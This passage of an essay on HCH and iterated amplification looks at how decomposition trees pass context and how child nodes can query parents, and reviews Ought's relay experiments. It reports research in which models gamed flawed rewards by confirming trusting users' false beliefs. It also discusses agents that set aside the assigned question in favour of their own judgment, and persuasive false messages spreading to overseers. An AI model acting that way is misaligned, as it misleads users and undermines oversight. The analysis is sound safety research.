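Knowing the purpose can also bias an answer. If the note mentions that the council likes the tunnel, the child may give a lower estimate for the tunnel without admitting why. Partly to keep stray details of the original question from influencing answers in this way, *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* recommends having a language model answer each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.

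The child also knows the purpose only as its parent describes it. Suppose the root wants the lowest cost over thirty years, but asks one node, "Which design can the city afford?" That node thinks the question is about this year's budget and tells its child, "We need a design that fits this year's budget." The child then compares building costs, which is what its parent asked for, but its answer steers the city towards the wrong design.

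### The chain of questions above it

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass down "the whole stack trace so far". A stack trace lists which part of a program called which. In the tree, it would be every question from the root down to the current node.

Vaniver wanted the list so that nodes could catch circular questions, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. For instance, the best fare depends on how many people will ride, which depends on how often the trains run, which depends on how much money the fares bring in. A node that sees only "How much money will fares bring in?" will ask what the fare is, and the same questions will repeat. A node that also sees the list can tell that the fare is still undecided and suggest trying one fare and checking the results. Vaniver also mentioned passing down a number for how finely the tree has already divided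 the question. A node could read this in almost no time and would at least know that the questions may be circular.

The chain also limits the distortion that builds up when assistants delegate through 100 layers. If each question is 10 words long, the last assistant could read the whole chain in four minutes and compare its task with the user's original question. The node that was told about this year's budget might notice that nobody above its parent had mentioned a budget.

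But the chain contains only questions. Both transit cities could start with "Which transit design should we build?" and go on to "Which design costs less to build?" Their chains would then be identical, and neither would include the grant or the thirty years. The chain also leaves out what other branches have discovered. The child comparing costs could read every question above it and still not learn that the tunnel needs a reinforced lining.

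### Pointers to the parent's workspace

With pointers, a parent can send everything it has without making the child read it. Ought implements them as nested messages. The parent puts square brackets around parts of its question, and the child sees a numbered pointer in place of each part. Ought returns to its multiplication example, which could continue like this:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| The parent writes | What is [300] × [5019]? |
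| The child sees | What is #1 × #2? |
| The child passes both pointers on unread | Which is larger, #1 or #2? |
| The child opens the first pointer | What is 300 × #2? |

Messages can contain other messages. Ought's example is a book stored as a chain, in which each piece holds a few sentences and a pointer to the rest.

The defender of HCH who imagined nodes organised like a scientific community also wanted each node to have a pointer to its parent for context. Ought's record of the whole tree could also provide this context if it covered a node's ancestors.

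Suppose the transit analyst sends "Which design costs less to build? #1", and the child opens #1. It finds three more pointers, labelled "The council's aims", "Report on the ground" and "Passenger forecasts". The council's aims are clearly worth opening. The report on the ground contains the remark about the reinforced lining, but a child comparing construction prices may see no reason to read about soil. The child has to decide whether the report is relevant before it knows what the report contains.

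Labels save a child from reading what its parent knows to be irrelevant, but they do little to help it find connections that nobody has made yet. If the analyst had written "Report on the ground (tunnel needs an expensive lining)", any child would open the report. But to write that label, the analyst must already have connected the lining with the cost comparison, and could then have put the lining in the question.

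The score example shows how this affects even a child that opens pointers sensibly. Suppose opening the pointer lowers the score by 2 points, and half of all questions are ambiguous like the one about length, while the other half are clear and score 10 without any context. A child that always opens the pointer scores 8. A child that never opens it also averages 8, from 6 on the ambiguous questions and 10 on the clear ones. A child that opens it only for ambiguous questions averages 9. This works because a careful reader can often see that a question is ambiguous. But a wrong question looks like a clear one, so a child following the same rule leaves the pointer closed when the context would help most.

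The child could delegate the search instead. It could divide a file of 100,000 words into 200 pieces and ask a helper about each, "Does this passage affect what either design costs to build?" Each helper needs two minutes to read its piece, and one of them would probably notice the lining. This seems the best answer, because the child no longer has to guess which document matters. But it still has to guess which topic to ask about, and a search for building costs won't find the council's preference for low running costs. Another drawback is that every node that searches this way makes 200 extra calls.

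Timing causes a separate problem, because pointers in Ought's basic design lead to fixed versions of a workspace. If the analyst sends out the cost question and the ground question together, the pointer in the cost question leads to a workspace without the ground report, so a more thorough search won't find it. Ought's proposal for persistent workspaces deals with this by keeping a workspace open after the child has replied. If the parent edits the question, the system marks the child's workspace as stale, and another worker revises the answer. The analyst could then add the lining to the cost question.

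A parent with ten children could forward each child's reply to the other nine, which takes only 90 messages. The child comparing costs would then read "Yes, with a reinforced lining" and look up the price, even if the analyst hadn't noticed that the lining matters. That would fix the tunnel example, but not the engineer's example of the weak laser signal if the laser and software nodes were in distant branches. Forwarding every reply to the whole tree wouldn't work either, because no node could read everything that a billion others had found.

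### One text for every node

Researchers could write the context once and give the same text to everybody, instead of attaching context to each question. Christiano proposed a way to produce such a text, which he called learning the prior. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. They were working on a different problem, that a model may learn things from far more data than any person can read, which makes its answers hard for people to supervise. But a tree could also use the text, because it gives people who see one question at a time some knowledge drawn from all of the data.

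Barnes's example is sorting photographs of dogs by breed, with the help of people who know what dogs look like but not what the breeds are called. They have a set D of labelled photographs, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. They also have a set D′ without labels, in which some huskies are on grass. A network trained on D in the usual way may learn that a white lower half means "husky". Barnes instead searches for a text z, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", that maximises

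log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every photograph x in D and its correct label y. Prior(z) is how likely people think z is before they see the data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who takes z as true gives to the correct label. People make these judgements for a sample of cases, and two models learn to imitate them, so that the search can score many candidate texts. Once it has found the best z, people use that text to label photographs from D′, and a final model learns from their labels.

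With invented numbers for 100 photographs of huskies, and logarithms to base 10, the scores might look like this:

| Text z | log Prior(z) | P of the correct label, per photograph | Sum over 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies look like wolves | −2 | 0.90 | −4.6 | −6.6 |
| Huskies have white ground beneath them | −6 | 0.90 | −4.6 | −10.6 |
| The same rule about white ground, if it fits D better | −6 | 0.99 | −0.4 | −6.4 |

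When both rules fit the photographs equally well, the sensible rule wins easily because of people's common sense. But if the snow identifies huskies a little more reliably than their looks do, the bad rule wins, even though people consider it 10,000 times less likely. People's view of z therefore has to be strong enough to compete with a large amount of data.

So z is judged on whether people can use it to predict the known answers in the labelled data, and on whether they find it plausible. One person can read and judge a page-long z, but a text that held everything a large model knows would be vastly longer. Barnes expects that people might need an impractical amount of time to engage with it all, and hopes that amplification or debate can help. For that to work, an aligned model would have to read z and pick out the relevant parts. Choosing them raises the same difficulty as choosing which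 pointer to open, although a model that has read the whole text is much better placed than a child that has read only the labels.

Judging a long z in pieces could also miss faults in how the pieces fit together. One reader of Barnes's post objected that the claims in z may interact in complicated ways, so rating the parts separately can't show how plausible the whole is. Suppose one chapter says that building costs are a fair guide to total costs, and another reports that tunnels cost far more to run than surface lines. Each chapter could pass on its own. Another commenter replied that people could have a tree to help them and would only need to judge whether a change makes z better or worse. That is easier, but a reviewer would still need to know which distant chapter a change affects.

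Some knowledge may not fit into words. Barnes thinks a text that conveyed everything a vision model knows about images would be extremely long, and suggests that z could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. Someone would then have to make sure the notes were true, since a part that detects snow would perform just as well on D if it were labeled "husky". *Notes on learning the prior* also treats the form of this background knowledge as the central issue.

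Even an excellent z can't include details specific to one case, as the parent's own notes can. A child would receive the same question and the same z for both transit cities. The text could include a reminder for every node to ask who pays the running costs, which would make a child more likely to qualify its answer, but the child still couldn't tell from it which city the question came from. The text also couldn't include what another node discovered ten minutes ago.

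The closest experiments optimise the instructions given to a single language model. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Caleb Biddulph and colleagues used a language model to rewrite another model's instructions repeatedly, keeping what earned more reward. In one of three settings with deliberately flawed rewards, the model earned reward by agreeing with trusting users' false beliefs. The optimised instructions told it in plain English to check the user's history, debunk the idea if the user was sceptical, and confirm it if the user was trusting. Across the settings, instructions that caused frequent cheating usually described it. When the researchers had a model delete those passages, cheating fell and real performance generally improved, though leftover phrases sometimes still encouraged cheating.

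This is some evidence that people could read and correct a shared text. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions led to as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. Some useful strategies may be hard to put into words, or the method for rewriting the instructions may have been too crude to find them. The experiments also didn't use people's judgements of plausibility to choose the text, the central step in Barnes's method, imitative generalisation. A commenter who saw strong similarities between the two methods knew of no experiments on imitative generalisation itself.

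### Losing the ability to reuse answers

More context also makes the tree's work harder to reuse. Vaniver noticed that a tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times because it's useful in many branches. Ought's store of past actions would avoid this repetition. But if every request for the lemma includes a different purpose, few contexts will match a stored one.

The proof that weak HCH reaches EXP shows how large the loss can be. In the 20-step example, about 5.2 billion agents shared only 441 different questions. Each agent is reached by a different route from the root, so if each also received the chain of questions above it, all 5.2 billion contexts would be different and the store would save nothing. The extra context would also be useless here, because the answer to each question doesn't depend on the route.

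Pointers avoid much of this loss. Ought observes that if a worker chose an action without opening a pointer, the same action will work for any content behind it. For example, workers can find the length of a list without looking at the items, so the stored steps will work for lists of anything. In the cell example, nodes could pass the chain down behind a pointer that nobody opens, and the 441 questions would still be enough. The tree loses the ability to reuse work only where a node reads the context.

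A shared z doesn't interfere with matching either, because it's the same in every workspace. But if someone revises z, the stored actions may all be out of date.

Some loss is unavoidable, and even desirable, because a store that matched questions alone would give both transit cities the same reply, which is the mistake that the extra context should prevent. A trained model doesn't need exact matches, since it can cope with inputs that differ slightly from those it has seen. But it will probably need more examples of people's work if the contexts are more varied.

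### Larger inputs and security

Extra context also undermines the security argument for keeping questions simple. If each parent asks 16 subquestions, Christiano needs each one to discard about 5 bits of information about the original question. A child that receives the chain knows its parent's question exactly, so the subquestion discards nothing. Only one possible parent is then left in his formula:

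µ(Q′) > µ(Q) / 32

This guarantees only that the child's question is at most 5 bits more complex than its parent's. Ten levels down, a question could be 50 bits more complex than the root question, but the argument depends on questions becoming simpler on the way down.

The size of the input also matters for safety. A question sent with its purpose falls in the range where Christiano was unsure, and a question sent with a chain of ten others is 286 bits, well above the 100 or so he considered unsafe.

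A low-bandwidth overseer could still receive context through pointers and expand it in very small pieces. Ought describes an extreme form called meta-execution, in which even the question arrives as "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". A text that would corrupt anyone who read all of it might then pass through the tree harmlessly. But if each node could read only 10 words, none could read the whole 20-word note about the council's aims. The tree would have to work out the note's meaning from its parts, just as it would have to translate a sentence that no node had read in full.

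High-bandwidth overseers don't have this difficulty. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders imagines summarizing the factors relevant to a decision for a highly competent person, who might decide well enough without an explicit theory of how to decide. But someone still has to know which factors are relevant, and a corrupted copy could use the summary to corrupt its reader.

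A shared text is riskier in one respect, because a harmful passage in z would reach every node. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) found no earlier systematic research on what happens when someone tampers with the queries or feedback used to optimise a prompt. However, there is only one z to protect. Biddulph and colleagues think a person could carefully inspect the single set of instructions that each of their runs produces. A team could spend a year checking a 2,500-word text, but it could never check a separate note for each of a billion nodes.

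## Can an agent send a question back up?

A parent that doesn't know which details matter can't attach them to its question, but the child may notice that something is missing as soon as it starts work. Suppose a node is working on "Will the new line be faster than the bus?", and the bus takes 30 minutes. The node asks a child, "How long is the proposed line?", and the child finds that the line is 14 kilometres long and that a train will cover it in 26 minutes. The child doesn't know that the parent needs the travel time, but it can see that the question has two possible answers.

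Small changes produce the other failures. If the parent asks, "How many kilometres long is the proposed line?", the question is clear but wrong, because distance alone won't show whether the train beats the bus. If another node discovers that the ground is too soft for the planned tunnel, the route will have to change, and a question that was fine when the parent asked it will be out of date.

### Giving the question back

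A child's simplest option is to decline to answer. In the comments on Christiano's post about HCH, Vaniver suggested that Hugh could send back "I didn't know how to make progress on the subproblem you gave me." This works even in weak HCH, because a reply can be any text. For example, the child could write, "I can't tell whether you want a distance or a time," and the parent could then ask a new child, "How many minutes will a train take to run the length of the line?"

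When a child refuses to answer, its parent needs to know why. In one of Ought's designs, each question comes with a budget of further calls, and a clearer question won't help a child that has run out and needs a bigger budget. A commenter on circular arguments in HCH described what can happen if such a child guesses instead. A node that is asked for 100 + 100 asks its child for 2 × 100. The child turns this back into 100 + 100 and asks a grandchild, which has no calls left and replies "150", and that answer is passed back to the top. A larger budget doesn't help if the nodes keep rephrasing the question in the same way, because the last one still has to guess. If the grandchild had said that it hadn't worked out the sum, the nodes above would have known not to use its number.

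Refusing takes up the parent's time, though. In the earlier scoring of this question, a child that knew what its parent wanted scored 10 and one that sent rough figures for both scored 6, so a refusal followed by a clearer question is worthwhile only if the extra round lowers the score by less than 4. If nine parents in ten want distances, guessing scores 9 on average, and the extra round has to lower the score by less than 1. Parents also have to deal with refusals instead of forwarding them. If each of 1,000 nodes at the bottom of a tree refuses 1 per cent of the time, and every node above gives up when one of its children does, the root will almost always receive a refusal.

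*ScopeAct* (2026) uses a form of refusal in AI agents that operate phone apps. A reasoning agent writes subgoals and a selection agent chooses actions on the screen. When the selection agent can't proceed reliably, it returns BREAK, and the reasoning agent examines the screen, the history and the reason for the interruption. The surrounding program can also interrupt, which may catch some problems that the selection agent misses.

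But a child that has been asked for kilometres has no trouble making progress. It finds the number and sends it.

### Asking the parent

In strong HCH, the child can ask for clarification without losing its work. When the parent sends "How long is the proposed line?", it gets back "In kilometres or minutes?" along with a pointer to the child's state after asking. The parent sends "Minutes, because I'm comparing it with the bus" to that pointer. The child still has its notes, so it can reply "26 minutes" at once. If the parent later wants the distance too, it can use the same pointer to ask for kilometres.

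The parent has now mentioned the bus, which wasn't in its original question, so the child might point out that trains will run every 20 minutes and buses every 4. If passengers wait half the interval on average, the journey takes 36 minutes by train and 32 by bus. So the time on the train was also the wrong thing to ask for, and the parent found out only because its first question happened to be ambiguous. If it had asked for "minutes on the train", the child would have had no reason to send a question back.

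The child could also write to the parent directly if the parent had given it a pointer to itself. But Ought's pointers lead to fixed versions, so the child would reach the parent only as it was when it sent the question. That version can explain which unit it wants, but it won't know about the soft ground if that report arrived later. It also can't pass a warning to the waiting parent, which learns only what the child puts in its reply.

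### Reading the record

Ought's "reflect" command returns a pointer to a record of the whole tree. If the record covers the child's ancestors, the child may not need to contact its parent. The child runs the command and passes the pointer to a helper with the question, "Which unit would be most useful to the node that asked me?" The helper opens the parent's workspace, sees "Will the new line be faster than the bus?", and replies "Minutes."

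This can also expose a wrong question. A child that has been asked for kilometres can send a helper to find out whether a distance would serve the parent's purpose, and the helper will probably say no. But the child has to think to check a question that looks clear. Requiring every node to check would solve that, but would add at least one call per question. Helpers would have to be exempt, because otherwise each would have to send its own helper to check the question it had received, and the checking would never end.

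Ought says that the record can replace communication only if what people wrote down matters much more than what they kept in their heads. If the parent's workspace contains only "Find out about the line", the helper learns no more than the child already knew. The record also includes only what people had written by the time the child asked for it, so it would miss a report on the ground that arrived ten minutes later.

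### Keeping the question open

Ought's persistent workspaces stay open after a reply so that workers can keep improving them. Each starts with an empty answer. Changing a question marks the child's workspace as stale, and changing an answer marks the parent's.

In the example, the child first replies, "14 kilometres, unless you meant the journey time." This makes the parent's workspace stale. A worker there changes the question to "How many minutes will a train take?", which makes the child's workspace stale, and another worker replaces the answer with "26 minutes". Later the report about the ground arrives, and the parent changes the question to one about a surface route. The same process produces a new answer, although the first child finished long ago.

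This mechanism is the best suited of Ought's to overtaken questions, because it can correct an answer after the child has sent it. Ought also mentions delaying subtasks until somebody needs the results. The parent could then wait for the ground report before asking about the line, which would avoid the wasted question but take longer.

Stale marks spread only along links that someone has created. If one child studies the ground and another studies the length of the line, a new ground report makes their parent's workspace stale, but not the other child's. A worker at the parent still has to notice that soft ground changes the route. If the parent asked for kilometres by mistake, its child's workspace can stay up to date even though the answer isn't useful.

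Each worker sees only one workspace, so Ought leaves the choice of which workspace to work on next to an algorithm. Ought suggests that going through all the workspaces repeatedly may be good enough in theory. If the algorithm starts at the root each time, a correction at the bottom of a ten-level tree moves up one level per pass and reaches the root on the tenth. Successive workers may also undo each other's changes. For example, one worker might change "kilometres" to "minutes", and the next, who doesn't know why, might change it back because the parent's other notes are in kilometres. A short note explaining the edit would prevent this.

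In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simpler arrangement for language models. A central model, the orchestrator, gives tasks to sub-agents that each have their own context. A sub-agent can pause at any point to report its progress to the orchestrator and request a change, with supporting evidence. The orchestrator can then change the sub-agent's task, context, tools or budget, and the sub-agent continues with its earlier work intact.

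Earlier systems typically waited until a sub-agent had finished or hit an error. Feng and colleagues argue that waiting for it to finish works badly, because a sub-agent that needs at least 30 steps to do coherent work has at most a 10 per cent chance of finishing within 3 steps of a problem that arises at a random moment. When they took away a tool at random, sub-agents that could ask for help recovered 92 per cent of the time, after an average delay of 1.67 steps.

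The system also did well on GAIA2, a set of tasks in which circumstances change while the agent works. With one of the three models tested, it completed 55.5 per cent, compared with 44.5 per cent for a single agent and 43.8 per cent for the best of the other orchestrated systems. Having the orchestrator check in every few steps was less effective overall. It helped on tasks whose requirements changed, but it could interrupt work that was going well.

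These results are good evidence that a worker often knows when it needs help, but much weaker evidence that it notices when it has been given the wrong question. A missing tool is hard to overlook, and the sub-agents were instructed to consider asking when they met an obstacle they couldn't deal with themselves. A sub-agent that is counting kilometres without difficulty meets no such obstacle, so that instruction gives it no reason to ask.

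### Asking for an approach first

A parent can also avoid asking a bad question by seeking advice before it splits the task. Stuhlmüller suggests first asking, "What approach should we take to this problem?" For example, the parent sends a child its own question, "Will the new line be faster than the bus?", and asks how to answer it. The child replies, "Compare the whole journey, including the wait, in minutes," so the parent knows what to ask for. The child sees the purpose before the parent has reduced it to a request for a length, although no question goes back up the tree.

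A poor question limits how useful the advice can be. If the city needs to know which option people would prefer to use, the adviser will help its parent give a good answer to the wrong question. Stuhlmüller thought that larger budgets for such questions could change the approach radically. However, the advisers are copies of the same person, so they add time to think about the problem but may not add new ideas.

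| Mechanism | Ambiguous: "How long is the line?" | Wrong: "How many kilometres long is it?" | Overtaken: the route changes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, with a reason | Works if the child notices | Rarely helps, since the child has no difficulty | No help |
| Asking the parent | Works if the child notices, and keeps its work | Helps if the parent happens to mention its purpose | Helps only if the parent has heard and says so |
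| Reading the record | Works if someone wrote the purpose down | Works if the child thinks to check | Covers only what was known at the time |
| Keeping workspaces open | Works after a round of edits | Helps if someone rereads the question | Works if a worker sees the connection |
| Asking for an approach first | Usually prevents it | Prevents it if the parent's own question is right | No help |

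### Whether the child asks

Several of these mechanisms depend on the child noticing a problem and choosing to mention it. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents rarely asked for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear. It recommends that users state beforehand which data an agent may use, what it may do and which changes need approval. That is sensible, but it again makes the parent responsible for anticipating what the child needs to know.

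Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, used a separate model to ask questions. Annotators first examined 824 logs from teams of language-model agents and classified the errors that arose when one agent passed work to another. In 29.1 per cent of cases the message left something out, such as a unit or a condition. In another 27.3 per cent, agents used the same words for different things. Lin and colleagues then trained a model to read each message along with its local context and, if necessary, ask one of the agents a short question. The training rewarded questions that settled the matter and penalised those that needed a follow-up. Accuracy improved by up to 4.69 per cent, while time and cost rose by less than 10 per cent.

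That is a modest gain for modest overhead. Using a separate model has the advantage that the receiving agent doesn't have to notice its own confusion. However, the largest group of errors, at 36.8 per cent, involved corrupted information, such as a wrong fact that an agent stated fluently. If an agent writes "The line is 41 kilometres long" when the correct figure is 14, the wording doesn't reveal the error.

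A form can expose some omissions with less effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a contractor who tells a company chatbot, "Need to fly to Sydney next week". The chatbot passes this on in ordinary prose, and the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. If the chatbot has to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the missing details are obvious. The framework also recommends telling or training agents to ask about gaps instead of filling them silently. A form with a box for the unit would fix the missing unit in "How long is the line?", but it wouldn't help if the parent confidently entered the wrong unit.

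### When the parent has gone

So far the parent has been available to explain what it meant. But Ought prefers to have a different worker take over whenever an answer arrives, so the worker who reads "Kilometres or minutes?" may not be the one who asked about the line. The new worker sees only the workspace, so it can answer if the question about the bus is there, but has to guess if all it finds is "Length of line?"

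The guess can do harm because the child receives it as the parent's own wish. In the earlier scoring example, a hint that was right 60 per cent of the time did not help a child that knew how unreliable it was. A child that treats the same hint as certain scores 6 on average, no better than if it had sent rough figures without asking, and it reports its answer with more confidence. Pausing the original worker until the child has finished avoids this problem, but it allows the private thinking that short tasks are meant to limit.

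### When the parent doesn't know

If the parent can't answer because its own parent never gave it the information, it can pass the query up another level, and so on. Whether this is practical depends on how many queries get answers along the way.

In Christiano's tree of ten levels, every node above the bottom has ten children. Suppose 1 per cent of the nodes send a query, and each ancestor can answer half the queries that reach it and passes on the rest. About 49,000 queries will then reach the root. At 30 seconds each, they would take about 400 hours to answer, but the person there has only one day. If each ancestor can answer nine-tenths, the root can expect about one query. In general, when every node has b children, each level has to answer more than 1 − 1/b of the queries, or the number reaching each node grows towards the root. The figures in this example are invented, and many of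 the queries would probably be duplicates, but the example shows why it matters that nodes near the bottom can settle most questions locally.

The root could delegate its many queries to new helpers, but they would know even less about what the root wants. The person at the root may also have to ask the user. The city council might not have decided whether it cares about speed at all.

Ought's basic designs assume that the question arrives complete and that the system affects the outside world only through its final answer. To hold a conversation, the tree would return "Do you care about speed or distance?" as its answer. The system would then add the council's reply to a list of observations and run the entire tree again with a pointer to the longer list. If the workspaces stay open, the rerun takes much less work, because only those that depended on the list have to be redone. But somebody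 still has to decide whether one node's doubt about a unit is worth taking to the council.

### The bootstrapping worry

An agent can easily look up a unit in its parent's workspace, but a flaw that involves distant branches is harder to notice. To see that a tunnel lining in one branch changes a cost comparison in another, some node has to connect two workspaces out of perhaps a billion, and no node can read more than a few.

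The tree could examine its own record piece by piece, but Ought suspects that this may be as hard as the original problem. A tree that reasoned well about large computations could use that ability to repair its own faults, but it may not reason that well until the faults are repaired, which Ought calls a possible bootstrapping issue.

This is a real concern, but it doesn't prove that reflection can't work. Finding a fault may be easier than avoiding it, just as it's easier to notice a contradiction between two reports than to write reports that never contradict each other. A tree that could find one fault in ten might fix those and then do better on the next attempt. In iterated amplification the helpers also improve from round to round, so H could ask A[n] to examine records that A[1] couldn't have understood. It's an open question whether this process would speed up or stall. It could stall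 if the faults it can't find at first are the ones that keep it from improving.

Requests for help can at least help identify which instruction caused a problem. Feng and colleagues used them to train the orchestrator. After each request, a model judged whether the orchestrator's earlier instructions had caused the problem. If a sub-agent found its task ambiguous, the orchestrator could learn to write a clearer one. If the user had changed the requirements, there was nothing to correct. With a small model as orchestrator, the full method completed 49.2 per cent of the GAIA2 tasks, compared with 46.1 per cent without this part of the training. This is a partial answer to the problem of the broken vase, where nobody could tell which node was at fault. It works best when the node affected by a bad instruction asks for help, because a child that returns kilometres without asking leaves no request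 to examine.

### Messages that spread

If a child can tell its parent more than it was asked, it can also tell its parent things that aren't true. The critic of HCH who compared its agents to an owner and a lawyer thinks this problem gets worse as the tree grows. In the critic's example, an agent far down the tree ignores its task and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the argument is compelling, the parent passes it on, and so does the next node, while dull messages go no further. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the root will be the ones people are most inclined to pass on, whether or not they are correct.

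Even if every agent is honest, a parent can receive a warning that is hard to ignore whether or not it is correct. In the transit example, a child might reply, "26 minutes, but the council must hear that this line will flood." The parent might need that warning, or the child might have misread a map.

The effect can build up quickly. If an alarming false message has a 50 per cent chance of passing each node and a dull true one has a 10 per cent chance, the false message is five times as likely to pass each node. A message that starts ten levels below the root has to pass nine nodes, so the false one is nearly 2 million times as likely to reach the root. Even if there were only one false alarm for every million dull truths at the bottom, about two false alarms would arrive for every dull truth. These percentages are made up, but any steady advantage for persuasive messages grows with the depth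 of the tree.

The critic added that people often play down evidence against their own answers without meaning to, or blame a wrong result on somebody else's subquestion. Messages whose weaknesses are hard to spot would also spread further. Another commenter thought the most durable of these patterns would probably look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature, rather than strange texts that brainwash the reader, because a pattern survives many retellings only if people repair it when it gets slightly garbled.

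One reply was that the tree could spend 90 or 99 per cent of its effort on monitoring itself and training its agents to reason carefully, which no human organisation could sustain. The critic objected that HCH would have to do this work too, and that designing good monitoring seemed about as hard as the alignment problem. This objection seems somewhat hasty. A rule such as "check any urgent claim before passing it on" is much easier to write than a solution to alignment, although people might not apply it well.

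Someone else proposed choosing the people carefully and giving them a laboratory, so that they could test many of their subquestions by experiment. The critic replied that most copies of the critic would politely refuse to take part in an HCH tree, but expected them to do fine in something more like a simulated society, with small teams and open forums. The critic was "a lot more optimistic" if the copies could run experiments, and thought persuasive messages probably wouldn't cripple the society because the copies would be looking out for them. But the critic wasn't confident of this, and noted that most people probably think a society of themselves would do well and are probably wrong.

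In the numerical example, experiments would have to undo a fivefold advantage at every level. If a check at each node lets through 90 per cent of true messages and 10 per cent of false ones, it cuts the false message's share relative to true ones by a factor of 9, which more than offsets the fivefold gain. After nine nodes, that relative share has fallen to about half a per cent of its starting value. This only works if the checks are independent. Nine nodes that all look at the same misleading flood map will all approve the same false alarm. Some claims also can't be tested with a quick experiment, such as "The council would regret this choice in thirty years."

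### When an agent answers a different question

Another difficulty is that a careful and honest agent, if allowed to reject questions whose answers wouldn't help, may also decide that its time is better spent on a different question.

One commenter on a philosophy paper about HCH argued that HCH responds to a text with another text, and that people are wrong to think of it as a machine for answering questions. If it faithfully imitates a person, it will respond as that person would. In the commenter's deliberately extreme example, someone asks for the capital of France, and the imitated person knows that writing "42" will save the world and that anything else will doom it. An HCH that shares the person's values will write "42". In a more realistic case, a user asks a fairly useful question, but another answer would do the world a thousand times more good. The commenter expected an aligned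 HCH to give that answer instead.

The paper's author replied that the first such system should be a meek research assistant that works on whatever people ask, including poor questions. The commenter didn't object to that goal, but pointed out that it weakens the case for trusting HCH, which was that HCH imitates a person. A meek assistant has to stop imitating the person when the person would have set the task aside. Rejecting every reply that strays from the question wouldn't change what the imitated person wants, and that person might look for ways to get the message across within an acceptable reply.

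*Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* makes a similar argument about debate between AI systems. The official question might be "What is 2 + 2?" One debater says "4". The other describes a way to make the world much safer and argues that the judge should reward this kind of answer. A judge who cares about consequences may well agree, since the decision shapes what the system learns to say in future. According to the post, debaters would move away from the question gradually as they became more capable, first clarifying it, then adjusting and extending it, and eventually ignoring it.

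The post leaves the consequences for HCH and iterated amplification less settled, partly because the agent doing the work may be a trained assistant whose motives differ from a person's. The post's argument also depends on very capable debaters. A reader objected that a judge can mark "4" as correct and still use the other answer, which seems right for a single debate. The post's reply is that the judge's choice also affects training, so the temptation remains.

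In a tree, the early stages of this change look helpful. A child that has been asked for kilometres might reply, "14 kilometres, but it takes 26 minutes if you're comparing it with the bus." The parent gets what it asked for and can ignore the rest. If the child replies only "26 minutes", it has decided for its parent which figure matters, and if it has misunderstood the purpose, the parent doesn't get the figure it needed. A child that replies "The city should buy more buses" has taken over its parent's job with far less information than its parent had. Requiring every node to answer the question as written before adding anything would probably prevent most of the damage, but a very short reply may not have room for both the answer and the warning.

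Limited context offers some protection here. According to the post, there should be less trouble when a judge sees only one small step of a debate, because the judge is likely to see the claim that the rules should be broken without the argument for it. Similarly, a child that knows nothing about the bus or the council has little reason to replace its question. More context would help the child spot a wrong question, but it would also give the child more reasons to choose a different one.

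The post also considers restricting answers to yes or no, or to a fixed list. This would largely solve the problem in practice, but it could be unsafe when the only safe answer is to point out a misunderstanding in the question. For example, a child that can send back only a number of kilometres can't reply at length about buses, but it also can't warn its parent that the comparison needs minutes.

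## What happened when people worked on isolated pieces?

Researchers can test the idea without a finished AI system by having people take the place of the copies in a small tree. Ought began running such experiments in 2018, arranging people in a chain in some and in a tree in others.

### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually call for a short program. One puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received a problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor, and worked for ten minutes. A new player then took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could confirm.

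The players started 40 problems, 25 of which had chains of more than five people. After 48 hours of work in total, they had solved four. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

This failure may partly reflect how thinly the players spread their time. Forty-eight hours is 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven turns (72 minutes) per problem, which might not have been enough even for a single player who remembered everything. A few of the failures were also near misses. On a problem called "A Scoop of Blancmange", 13 turns produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001.

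The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on "Pandigital Step Numbers". The problem is to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program kept a record of which digits had appeared, but one line marked the number's first digit as missing, and this mistake was still there when the last player finished. A program with that mistake would reject 9876543210, because its only 9 is the first digit.

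A simple test would probably have exposed the fault. A correct program finds exactly one ten-digit number that qualifies, 9876543210, while the faulty one finds none. But a player with ten minutes had to read the problem, the notes and a long program before thinking of a test. Unlike in the tunnel example, where every workspace looked sensible and the fault lay between them, this fault was in a single line that any of the later players could have opened, and being short of time was enough to make them miss it.

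One player later described being handed ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step. In one problem about prime numbers, somebody had noted that the solution needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player could write the test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, so it was close to a self-contained question. Finding a bug was usually not self-contained, because it required understanding both the problem and the code.

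Players began to label their notes, cross out dead ends and spend part of a turn tidying up for the next person. Ought found that people needed several attempts to learn to do this, because the natural way to use ten minutes is to make as much progress as possible. The critic of HCH who compared its agents to an owner and a lawyer passed on a bleaker account from another participant, who said that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Four solved problems are too few to show much of a pattern, but the account is plausible, since some of the volunteers couldn't have solved these problems even alone.

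The relay is weak evidence about HCH. Players worked in a sequence rather than a tree, and all of them could read the original problem, so they missed the larger purpose only if they lacked time to take it in. The relay mostly tested whether people could pass on their understanding through notes. Most of the players were also new to working this way. The organisers made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on problems of this kind. The project's leader said afterwards that it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

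### Reading tests in a tree

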